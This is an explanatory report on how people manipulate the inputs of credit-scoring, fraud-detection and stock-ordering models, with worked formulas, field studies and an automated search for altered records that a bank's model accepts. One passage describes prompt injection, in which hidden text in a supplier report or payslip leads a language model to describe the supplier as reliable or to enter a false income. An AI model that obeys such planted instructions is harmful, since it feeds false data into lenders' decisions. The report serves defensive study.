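# Input manipulation of AI decision-support systems in credit approval, fraud detection and supply chains

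## How credit, fraud and supply-chain systems turn inputs into recommendations

Banks, payment firms and manufacturers use statistical models to judge loan applications, spot fraudulent payments and decide how much stock to order. These models are decision-support systems. They score a case or recommend an action, and a person or an automatic rule then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Input manipulation means changing the data given to a model in order to change its recommendation. This is possible because much of the data comes from people or firms with a stake in the result. A borrower fills in her own application, a thief with a stolen card chooses what to buy, and a supplier quotes its own delivery times.

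Much of input manipulation is ordinary fraud, and people lied to bank clerks long before credit models existed. Automation makes fraud easier to repeat because one model applies the same rule to every case. A trick that works once will probably work again until somebody changes the model, and an attacker who can submit many cases can search for such tricks methodically.

### From a loan application to a probability of default

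Take an invented applicant who wants to borrow €10,000. She states a monthly income of €2,500, and her debt payments, with the new loan included, would come to €1,000 a month, or 0.4 of that income. A credit bureau (a company that pools lenders' records of who repaid and who did not) reports one missed payment in the past two years. She has held her job for three years. The lender's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

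z = −4.5 + (4 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 1) − (0.1 × 3) = −2.4

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^2.4) ≈ 8.3%

The lender estimated the weights from past loans whose outcomes it knows. Many banks now use more complex models. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found that the 13 European banks they studied relied mainly on models built from decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. These models also turn an application into a probability.

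To reach a recommendation, the lender compares the probability of default, p, with a cut-off, the value at which the recommendation changes. Suppose a repaid loan earns €600 and a default costs €8,000. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 600 exceeds p × 8,000, which means p must be below 600/8,600, or about 7%. With that cut-off, the system recommends refusal when p is 8.3%.

The applicant supplied her income, length of employment and loan amount, perhaps with payslips as evidence. The credit bureau reported the missed payment. The lender set the weights and the cut-off and, if she already banks there, supplied her account history. Her stated income is a mutable input, meaning one that the interested party can change. It is much harder for her to change her bureau record.

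Whether a person makes the credit decision depends largely on the size of the loan. Models generally support a human decision, but some small retail loans are approved automatically, according to the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which draws on what those same 13 banks reported.

### From a card payment to an approval, a block or a queue

A fraud model scores a card payment while the customer waits. In an invented case, somebody pays €240 to an online electronics shop at two in the morning, from a phone the bank has not seen before. The bank's model uses gradient boosting, one of the established techniques that the ECB found in fraud detection. This method builds many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model scores the payment 0.35. The bank approves payments that score below 0.1, blocks those above 0.8 and sends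 the rest, including this one, to an analyst, who may ring the cardholder.

This system therefore has two cut-offs, which depend as much on staffing as on statistics. A bank gains little by sending 4,000 cases a day to analysts who can examine only 400.

In card-fraud detection, the interested party is whoever holds the card details. A thief who has them chooses the amount, shop, time and delivery address, and has considerable influence over what the bank can see of the device used. The shop and the card network supply the merchant's category and, for payments in person, the terminal's location. The bank adds the cardholder's past spending and running counts, such as the number of payments in the last hour. Although the bank calculates these counts, they depend on the payer's actions, so a thief can keep them low by spacing out payments.

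In the ECB workshops, banks described models that raise alerts in real time for investigators to follow up. Every bank kept some human involvement, though sometimes only after the model had acted, for instance when a client complained. A reviewer at that stage can correct a wrongful block but cannot stop a fraudulent payment that the model has already let through. The bank trains the next version of the model on outcomes confirmed by investigators and cardholders.

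### From a sales history to an order

Unlike the other two systems, a forecasting system outputs a quantity. Suppose a firm's forecast for one product is 100 units a week and reported sales last week were 150 (the numbers are again invented). A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the forecast a fixed share of the way towards the latest figure. With a share of 0.2, the new forecast is 100 + 0.2 × (150 − 100) = 110 units. The firm wants enough stock to cover three weeks of forecast demand plus a safety stock of 60, and it already has 220 units in the warehouse or on their way, so it orders (3 × 110) + 60 − 220 = 170 units. If reported sales had been 100 and the stock the same, it would have ordered 140.

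The supply-chain system calculates the order from the forecast without applying a cut-off, so a false sales figure changes the order however small the error. In credit approval, a false income does not help an applicant if it still leaves her just short of the cut-off.

The source of the figures depends on the firm's place in the chain. A retailer has its own sales records, but a manufacturer may see only the orders and forecasts that its customers send, and customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppliers report their own capacity and delivery times, and they also have a stake in the outcome. Outside firms provide weather data, market data and shipment tracking, while the manufacturer supplies stock counts, promotion plans and the size of the safety stock. Typically, planning software releases routine orders by rule, and a planner reviews only those above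 a set size or value. This limit is another cut-off, and nobody examines an inflated order that stays below it.

### Four kinds of manipulation

A false input is a record, document or message that misstates the facts, whether or not anyone designed it to fool a particular model. If the loan applicant reports an income of €3,200 instead of her actual €2,500, the ratio of her debt payments to her reported income falls to 0.31, the estimated probability of default drops to 6.0%, and the system recommends approval. She can do this without knowing anything about the model, because it is common knowledge that lenders prefer higher incomes.

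Evasion means changing the inputs of a case so that a trained model misclassifies it. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of such attacks on models that use tabular data. In their example, a fraud detector classifies a fraudulent payment as legitimate when the amount changes from €100 to €101. The usual formal definition is that, given a model f and a record x whose true class is y, the attacker looks for a record x′ within a small distance of x such that f(x′) ≠ y.

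That definition comes from research on images, where a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small change to its pixels. It fits tables badly. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but changes the applicant's real risk, so a refusal would be correct. Other changes produce impossible records, such as one whose total debt differs from the sum of its parts. A more useful concept for defenders is the feasible record, a manipulated record that obeys the same rules as real records and changes only mutable inputs.

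A false income differs from evasion in where the error lies, though both leave the model wrong about the person. The test is whether the recommendation would have been right if every field had been true. Someone who really earned €3,200 would be an acceptable risk, so in the case of the inflated income the model is sound and the record is false. The remedy is to check the income against an independent source that the interested party can neither write to nor choose. The recommendation on the €101 payment was wrong even though the payment really was for €101. A check of the facts finds nothing to correct, so the bank has to repair the model. A lender that spends its whole security budget on making the model robust will keep approving applications with plausible false data. An attacker can also combine the methods by finding out which false income just clears the cut-off, in which case the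 lender needs both remedies.

Poisoning corrupts the data used to train or update a model. A gang might make hundreds of small purchases with cards it controls and dispute none of them. The bank records the purchases as legitimate, and the next version of its detector treats the pattern as harmless. None of the banks that Singh and colleagues studied lets a model keep learning automatically after deployment, so corrupted records take effect only when the bank retrains the model, and it can inspect the data first. The smoothing forecast updates immediately with each week's sales report, without a pause for inspection, so a phantom order is both a false input and an act of poisoning.

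In prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a language model (a system that reads and writes text) will process, intending the model to follow them. For example, a supplier might hide a sentence in its annual report instructing any software that summarises the document to describe the supplier as reliable. A credit model that takes a dozen numerical fields cannot be manipulated this way because it does not process text. No bank in the ECB workshops reported using generative AI (models that produce text or other content) for credit scoring or fraud detection.

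The exposure to hidden instructions lies in the steps around the scoring model. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) lists summarising and classifying documents among banks' uses of AI. If a language model reads a payslip and fills in the income field, an instruction hidden in the payslip can make it enter a false figure, which the credit model then receives as an ordinary number. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI for some purpose, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*.

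### Measuring a model when fraud is rare

A defender needs to know how well a system performs on ordinary data before asking how well it withstands manipulation. Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is close to useless for judging fraud detection because fraud is rare. If 200 of 100,000 payments (0.2%) are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.8% accurate but catches no fraud. A detector that flags 960 payments, 160 of them fraudulent, is less accurate, at 99.2%, because it makes 840 mistakes (800 false alarms and 40 missed frauds). Its recall, the share of all fraud it catches, is 80%, and its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is about 17%. A manager can use recall to judge how much fraud gets through and precision to judge how much of the analysts' time goes on honest customers.

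Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. Two other measures summarise a model's performance across all cut-offs. ROC AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (a fraud) above a random negative one, and random guessing gives 0.5. For example, a model might score two fraudulent payments 0.9 and 0.4, and four legitimate ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the eight pairs of one fraudulent and one legitimate payment, it ranks all but one correctly (it puts the 0.7 above the 0.4), so its ROC AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

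PR-AUC summarises precision and recall instead. A common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking from the top and average the precision at each fraud. The first fraud is in first place, where precision is 1. The second is in third place, where two of the top three payments are fraudulent, so precision is 0.67. The average is 0.83.

Replacing each legitimate payment with 100 payments that have the same score reduces fraud to 0.5% of the total. ROC AUC stays at 0.875 because the proportion of correctly ranked pairs does not change. But an analyst must now review 100 legitimate payments between the first fraud and the second, so precision at the second fraud is only 2/102, and PR-AUC falls to 0.51. PR-AUC is more informative for rare events, provided that the models are compared on data with the same share of fraud. The share matters because, in a large sample, a model that ranks at random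 gets a PR-AUC of about that share, not 0.5.

A high value on either measure is not evidence that a model resists manipulation, because an attacker picks cases that an ordinary test set may not contain. To measure resistance, researchers use robust accuracy, which Dyrmishi and colleagues define as the share of manipulated records that the model still classifies correctly.

### How widely firms use these systems, and how many decide alone

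The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe only the participating firms.

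The regulators asked 105 of the firms detailed questions about AI agents, which are systems that can pursue a goal with limited human direction. According to DIGIT, 80% of these firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes or initiate payments, even counting plans for the coming year.

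People don't necessarily make nearly all the decisions, because a system can decide without a person even if it isn't an agent. An old scoring model does this when it has a rule that approves every small loan below the cut-off. The 2024 edition of the survey asked more broadly about AI uses of every kind. About 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions and a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. These are shares of uses, not of decisions, and a single use may decide ten cases a year or ten million.

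In the euro area, more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, the ECB said in February 2026. Ten banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring. They were about 67% of the large banks that reported such systems in production, which implies a total of about 15. The ten that used AI for fraud detection were about 26%, which implies about 38. Out of the 110 large banks in the supervisor's 2024 data, that is roughly one in seven for credit and one in three for fraud. The credit figure may well undercount scoring models because, as Singh and colleagues note, it is still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. All these surveys cover financial firms, so they give no figure for supply-chain forecasting and ordering.

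The ECB document is inconsistent about how many loans are decided without human review. Its summary describes small retail loans as "sometimes" automated, but a later page uses "often". A reported "human in the loop" doesn't guarantee a review either, because some banks used the phrase for an employee who only explained credit decisions to customers who asked. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, is a separate problem.

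## List who controls each input and what they gain by changing it

The first step in protecting a decision-support system is to list its inputs. For each input, the defender records who writes it, who else could change it, how easily it can be changed, what someone would lose by falsifying it, how much it affects the recommendation, and whether an independent source can confirm it.

Insiders and business partners belong on the list of possible manipulators, along with borrowers, cardholders and suppliers. A broker who earns commission on each loan may enter the applicant's income, and a loan officer with a sales target can change it later. A shop that sells electronics can describe itself to the card network as a grocer. Warehouse staff who steal stock have a reason to keep including it in inventory counts.

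The list below covers the three invented systems for loans, card payments and stock orders. The effects on loans and orders follow from those systems' formulas, with the firm's stock cover set at three weeks to match its supplier's delivery time. The fraud scores were made up for this list.

| Field | Who could change it, and why | Ease of change | Cost of a false value to its author | Effect on the recommendation | Independent check |
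|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: monthly income | Applicant, to get the loan; broker, for commission | Easy | Forged payslip; prosecution if caught | €3,200 instead of €2,500: default probability falls from 8.3% to 6.0% | Tax record |
| Loan: years in job | Applicant; a friendly employer | Easy | Small | 5 instead of 3: 8.3% to 6.9% | Social-security record |
| Loan: missed payments | Staff of the lender that reported them, as a favour | Hard | Dismissal of the accomplice | 0 instead of 1: 8.3% to 3.9% | The bureau is one already |
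| Card: payments in the last hour | Thief, by spacing them out | Easy | Time, in which the owner may report the theft | 1 instead of 5: fraud score falls from 0.60 to 0.35 | No use: the count is true |
| Card: merchant category | Shop, to get more payments approved | Moderate | Loss of its card contract | Grocer instead of electronics: 0.35 to 0.08 | Test purchase |
| Stock: reported sales | Customer, to secure supply | Easy | Surplus goods, unless it can cancel | 150 instead of 100: order rises by 30 units | Weak: the customer also owns the till records |
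| Stock: delivery time | Supplier, to sell more | Easy | Business lost to faster rivals | 4 weeks instead of 3: order rises by 110 units | The firm's own delivery log |
| Stock: units in the warehouse | Staff, to hide theft | Easy for insiders | Dismissal; prosecution | 50 missing units still counted: order is 50 too small | Recount by outsiders |

The fields that need attention first are easy to falsify, hard to check and able to change the recommendation. Missed payments have the largest effect on the loan, but the applicant would need an accomplice at another lender to remove one. Length of employment has much less weight, but adding two false years is enough to bring this applicant below the 7% cut-off. A field's average importance is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs attention. A better test is to take real cases near the cut-off, change one field by a plausible amount and score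 them again, then repeat with pairs of fields. Calculated fields also need a row, because a ratio of debt payments to income is only as trustworthy as the income figure.

### When a false value is worth its cost

Researchers study the weighing of gain against cost under the name of strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between Jury, who designs a classifier f, and Contestant, who knows something about it and can change his features before Jury classifies him. Contestant starts with features x and chooses the features x′ that maximise

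benefit of the decision f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly according to the original x, and must choose f knowing that he will respond in this way.

In an invented example, a lender approves everyone who states a monthly income of at least €3,000, and people who really earn that much are good risks. The loan is worth €300 to an applicant. Each euro of overstated income costs her 50 cents, counting forged paperwork and the risk of discovery, so she gains by lying if she overstates her income by less than €600. The lender notices the lies and raises the cut-off to €3,600.

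| True income | Cost of reaching €3,000 | Result | Cost of reaching €3,600 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,300 | €350 | No lie, no loan | €650 | No lie, no loan |
| €2,600 | €200 | Lie, loan | €500 | No lie, no loan |
| €2,900 | €50 | Lie, loan | €350 | No lie, no loan |
| €3,200 | €0 | Loan | €200 | Loan only with a lie |
| €3,700 | €0 | Loan | €0 | Loan |

At the old cut-off, the lender approves two people it should refuse. At the new one, it makes no mistakes, but only if the applicant on €3,200 lies. If she is honest, the lender refuses her a loan she could have repaid and loses a good customer.

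The higher cut-off also works only if each false euro of income costs every applicant the same. If the applicant on €2,600 has a cousin in a payroll office, a false euro might cost her only 10 cents. She can then spend €100 to report €3,600 and get the loan. The honest applicant on €3,200 is refused, so the lender is selecting partly for access to forged payslips.

Making lies more expensive harms honest applicants less than raising the cut-off does. If income checks raise the cost to €3 per false euro, nobody gains by adding more than €100, so a cut-off of €3,100 works as well as €3,600 did. The threat of an audit has a similar effect, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues for including it in the theory.

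With one field and one common cost, a firm can find the right cut-off by hand. For larger problems, Hardt and colleagues give fast, nearly optimal methods for a restricted family of cost functions, but finding the best classifier in general is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in a practical time for large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than similar rules. For most firms, not knowing the costs is the more pressing problem.

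### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) measured these costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where digital lenders score applicants partly on how they use their phones. They built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent and the length of calls. Financial regulations barred them from lending, so they paid participants according to what the app inferred about them.

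In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which let the researchers observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square. Someone who normally sends x texts and earns β for each one then chooses x′ to maximise

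βx′ − ½c(x′ − x)²

The best choice is x′ = x + β/c, so the size of the response reveals c. The estimates of c were 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made, so a reward of one cent per action adds about 29 texts a week for a typical participant, but only about two calls.

Björkegren and colleagues found that receiving calls was harder to manipulate than making them. Texts received, however, were only slightly harder to change than texts sent (0.037 against 0.035), presumably because people can ask their friends to write. A field that other people write therefore offers little protection if they will write it on request. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

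The researchers then built two kinds of linear model. The ordinary kind chooses an intercept α and a weight β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the payment the person ought to get. The strategy-robust kind minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

which replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself would provoke. A large weight on a cheap behaviour now counts against the model during training. To identify high earners, the ordinary model paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The robust model left the weight on calls nearly unchanged, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents and ignored texts received. It made a new deduction for evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

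Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the weights and a calculator for their earnings. Across all the characteristics tested, the typical error in payments with the weights disclosed was $4.64 for the ordinary model and $4.13 for the robust one, an 11% reduction that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). With the weights hidden, the errors were $3.78 and $3.71, a difference too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The robust model performed about 2% worse on unmanipulated data.

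The method may help less elsewhere. For income alone, the improvement was not statistically significant. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they chose the characteristics partly because the two models produced different rules for them, a choice that probably overstates the robust model's advantage. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and participants who gamed the app risked no prosecution. The robust model was compared with a simple linear model, whereas the banks that Singh and colleagues studied mostly use decision trees.

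Even so, a firm can fill in the cost column by running a similar experiment, or start with informed guesses if it cannot run randomised trials. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by these predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations of the disclosed income rule, using the guesses still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for measured costs. The guesses made almost no difference to the rule for intelligence.

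In further simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, deleting every field that is easy to change sometimes made predictions worse, because a manipulable field can still carry information. Clean training data do not solve the problem either. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) use a theoretical model to show that penalised regression, the family that includes the ordinary Kenyan model, becomes biased when people start manipulating the inputs only after training.

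### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes to an input make the applicant a better risk. If the invented borrower pays off a debt that costs her €125 a month, she has more money to meet the new instalments. Her ratio of debt payments to income falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and her estimated probability of default falls from 8.3% to 6.9%, just below the cut-off. She could get the same score by falsely claiming an income of €2,857 instead of €2,500, but she would be no more able to meet the instalments.

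For each input that a person can change, the inventory should therefore say whether a genuine change would alter the outcome the model predicts. The answer can depend on how the person makes the change. If a borrower pays off her debt with an unrecorded loan from her brother, the credit bureau reports less debt even though she still owes the same amount. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile-money accounts. A lender that rewards savings may be encouraging a useful habit or attracting borrowed deposits that are withdrawn after approval, and it can tell which only by tracking the balance over time.

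One way to encourage improvement is to restrict the model to inputs that cause the outcome, as an exam does when it makes students learn the subject. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) note in an earlier version of their paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, that such a model may predict less well. Many good predictors are symptoms of the outcome, not causes. In the Kenyan data, people who made more calls had higher incomes, but making more calls would not raise a person's income.

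### Secrecy about the model

The Kenyan experiment partly supports the common objection that applicants cannot game a model they cannot see. When participants did not know the weights, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. Disclosing the weights raised the ordinary model's error by 23% and the robust model's error from $3.71 to $4.13.

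But those participants had a week for each challenge, and a determined fraudster has longer. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, worked out the pattern, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Insiders may not need to experiment. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren and colleagues report that after local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility formula for a public programme, manipulation reached a sum equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. People can also often guess which lie would help them. After an Indonesian census added a question about flat-screen televisions, households under-reported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

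Secrecy can even backfire. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error when a lender hides a classifier that it designed to withstand manipulation, and they identify conditions under which it is positive. For example, the lender set the €3,600 cut-off because it expected good applicants on €3,200 to overstate their income. If they do not know the cut-off, they may state the truth and be refused loans. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding the model can also multiply the worst-case number of mistakes when a lender keeps updating it and applicants react to a mixture of past versions. These are mathematical results, and the Kenyan data point the other way, so whether secrecy increases errors in a particular market is an empirical question.

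Firms often combine secrecy with regular retraining, hoping to correct the model faster than people learn to game it. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retrained models performed almost as well as the robust model after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, they eventually did worse than a model that was never retrained. Each new version is fitted to the manipulation that the previous version provoked, and people then respond to the new weights.

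Secrecy also hurts honest applicants, because they cannot learn which real improvements would help them, and EU data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. A sensible compromise is to keep the exact weights private, record who knows them, and design the system assuming they will leak. The Kenyan cost estimates predicted one effect of disclosure well. They implied that replacing a hidden ordinary model with a disclosed robust one would raise the error by 9.8%, and the actual increase was 9.3%. They were less accurate for the disclosed ordinary model, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. A firm should therefore trust estimates of this kind more for choosing between models than for budgeting its losses.

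## Trace how false inputs change a credit decision

How much an applicant must falsify a field to be approved depends on how far her score is from the cut-off and how much weight the model gives that field. For a logistic regression, a defender can calculate the amount exactly.

### The smallest income lie that works

An invented applicant earns €2,000 a month. Her true details give a 9% probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. The model uses the natural logarithm of income with a weight of −0.6, so a given percentage rise in income has the same effect at every income level.

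The weighted sum in a logistic regression equals the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)):

at 9%: ln(0.09 / 0.91) = −2.3136

at 8%: ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.4423

Her log-odds must therefore fall by about 0.129. If she multiplies her income by k, they fall by 0.6 × ln k, so she needs

ln k = 0.129 / 0.6 ≈ 0.215, which gives k ≈ 1.24

She gets the loan by overstating her income by about 24%, writing €2,480 in place of €2,000. Her chance of defaulting is still 9%.

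The same calculation for other starting points and weights gives these minimum overstatements:

| True probability of default | Weight −0.3 | Weight −0.6 | Weight −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 9% | 54% | 24% | 11% |
| 10% | 126% | 50% | 23% |
| 12% | 348% | 112% | 45% |

With the original weight, an applicant at 8.5% needs to exaggerate her income only modestly, while one at 12% must claim more than twice her real income, which may look implausible for her job. Successful lies about income should therefore be most common among applicants who would otherwise have been narrowly refused.

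The columns show what happens when a lender relies on a self-reported field. Income may deserve a large weight because it predicted repayment well in past data, but a larger weight also lets a smaller lie change the decision. The same lie can count twice if the model contains another field calculated from income. Suppose this model also gives a weight of 1 to the ratio of debt payments to income, and the applicant's true ratio is 0.30. Overstating her income now lowers the ratio too, so the overstatement she needs falls from 24% to about 16%.

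Models built from decision trees have no such formula for the smallest overstatement of income that would change the decision. Their score stays the same until the stated income crosses a threshold in one of the trees, and then it jumps, so a lender has to find that amount by rescoring the application with different incomes.

A small lie also costs the lender little. If a repaid loan earns €600 and the lender breaks even at an 8% chance of default, then a default costs €6,900. Lending to the applicant with a 9% chance of default therefore loses €75 on average (0.91 × 600 − 0.09 × 6,900), and lending to the one with a 12% chance loses €300. The total loss depends on how many people lie and on whether they are riskier than their true details suggest.

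### Loan officers who tried again

Records from one large European bank bear on both points. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 of the bank's loan officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. About 117,000 of these became loans, and the researchers could follow repayments until May 2011.

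The bank's system rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a logistic formula that combined five scores: an external credit score, a score for personal details such as age, two scores for the applicant's existing account and loans at the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. The loan officer typed in the data. If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system refused the loan. The officer could not overrule the refusal, but she could change an entry and request a new rating.

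The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. One risk-management database stored all 442,255 attempts, and loan officers generally did not know this. The bank required documents such as a salary certificate but checked them afterwards, in random samples.

The pay scheme gave officers a reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. On average, the fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so officers gained far more by getting an application past the cut-off than by improving one that had already passed. On 1 January 2009, worried about the financial crisis, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged.

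The average number of attempts per application shows how they responded:

| First rating | Before January 2009 (14 or better passes) | From January 2009 (11 or better passes) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

The number of attempts jumped between ratings 14 and 15 before the change, and between 11 and 12 afterwards. If weak applications simply needed more corrections, the jump would have stayed where it was. Officers also made fewer attempts than before for applicants rated 15 or worse, who were now further from the cut-off.

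In May 2009, for example, a customer applied for €4,000, and the loan officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of approval. She changed the income to €1,950, which made no difference, and then the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. She then rejected the application manually and entered debts of €19,000, which brought the rating back to 12. Less than a minute later, she changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan. The five attempts took 13 minutes.

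Among applications that failed at first, the financial score, which depended on entries the officer controlled, improved significantly by the last attempt, while the external score and the scores for existing accounts and loans hardly changed. About 16% of these applications, or roughly 5,600, eventually got a passing rating. Some must have passed because the officer honestly corrected typing errors or added forgotten assets.

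Berg and colleagues used later defaults to separate corrections from manipulation. If officers were only correcting mistakes, loans with the same final rating should default equally often, however many attempts they took. In the year after the loan, that was broadly true of loans well inside the cut-off. In the last rating class that passed, it was false:

| Final rating and period | Defaults after one or two attempts | Defaults after three or more |
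|---|---|---|
| 14, before January 2009 | 7.1% | 12.1% |
| 11, from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

These gaps probably understate the effect, because an application with only one false re-entry has just two attempts and is counted in the comparison group. The €75 loss in the invented example also seems too low for loans with false entries, since borrowers who needed several attempts were riskier than others with the same final rating.

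Two further patterns support this. Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, which left little time to check anything with the customer. Defaults were also higher when officers reduced the stated debts and costs, whereas increasing income or assets made no clear difference. An officer needs a document to add income but not to leave out a debt, so a lender that checks payslips carefully but accepts the applicant's own list of debts is still exposed to the easier form of manipulation.

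The researchers never saw customers' true debts, so they inferred manipulation from the pattern of attempts and defaults. They could not tell whether a customer had helped with a false entry. The evidence on the effect of pay is also indirect, because every officer worked under the same scheme and there was no fixed-salary group for comparison. However, officers made more attempts for larger loans, which paid larger fees. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the journal version published seven years later, reports that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year, and estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

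A controlled experiment at another bank gives firmer evidence that paying loan officers by volume harms lending, though through a different mechanism. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found that officers paid by volume made 31% more new loans, and that the default rate rose by 24% although the approved borrowers looked no different on paper. The bank's default model lost its predictive power. They blame officers who overlooked unfavourable soft information, meaning impressions and facts that do not fit into a form. A rise in defaults under such a scheme therefore does not by itself show that anyone falsified a field. The repeated attempts and extra defaults in the earlier case point to false entries because both cluster at the cut-off.

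### Searching for altered records that a bank's model accepts

The loan officers found their false values by hand, a few attempts at a time. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues automated the search against a real model in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (2020). BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, used the model to decide whether customers could make payments that would overdraw their accounts. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees. The system approved requests automatically and sent only refusals to an employee, who could overrule them. If the model accepted a manipulated request, no employee would review it before the money left.

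Each request had 46 fields, of which the researchers treated 16 as mutable. The other 30 included information that the bank controls or calculates from a customer's history. The altered record also had to obey rules. Some fields had upper and lower limits, some could take only certain values, and some had to agree with others. For example, a field for the share of income that goes on loan repayments must equal the repayments divided by the income. (This example comes from the study, but the bank kept its real fields confidential.) Given a refused request x₀, the task was to find the record x that is

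as close as possible to x₀, such that the model approves x, x obeys every rule, and the immutable fields are the same as in x₀

The researchers first tried three established attacks that do not account for such rules. One changed the fields that determine each tree's vote. The other two, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, came from image research and need a neural network, so the researchers trained one to imitate the forest and attacked that network.

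| Attack | Changed the model's answer | Also obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 17.3% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 80.0% | 0% |

Every success in the first column was a record that could not exist in the bank's data, but a security team that looked only at that column would have concluded that the model was highly vulnerable. Adapting the tree attack to respect the rules did not help either. A few of its records were valid and about a quarter changed the model's answer, but none of the valid records changed it.

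Ghamizi and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, a search method that improves a set of candidates by selection and random change. For each refused request it created 40 versions with different values in the mutable fields, kept the better ones, combined and altered them, and repeated this for 10,000 rounds. "Better" meant a lower value of

2 × (model's probability of refusal) + 1 × (distance from the original) + 100 × (1 / amount requested) + 1,000 × (average violation of the rules)

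The large last weight pushes the search towards valid records first. The search may still pass through invalid records, which lets it reach valid combinations it could not find by changing one field at a time.

The team ran the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused. For 17.2% of them, it found altered records that obeyed the rules and were approved. For 8.45%, about 340 requests, the approved overdraft was also above 1,000 currency units, the level the researchers considered worth an attacker's effort. The search often found several solutions for the same request, so these requests yielded more than 13,000 altered records. Without the formula's distance term, the search moved so far from the original that none of its records obeyed the rules, and without the term for the amount, no approved overdraft exceeded 1,000 units.

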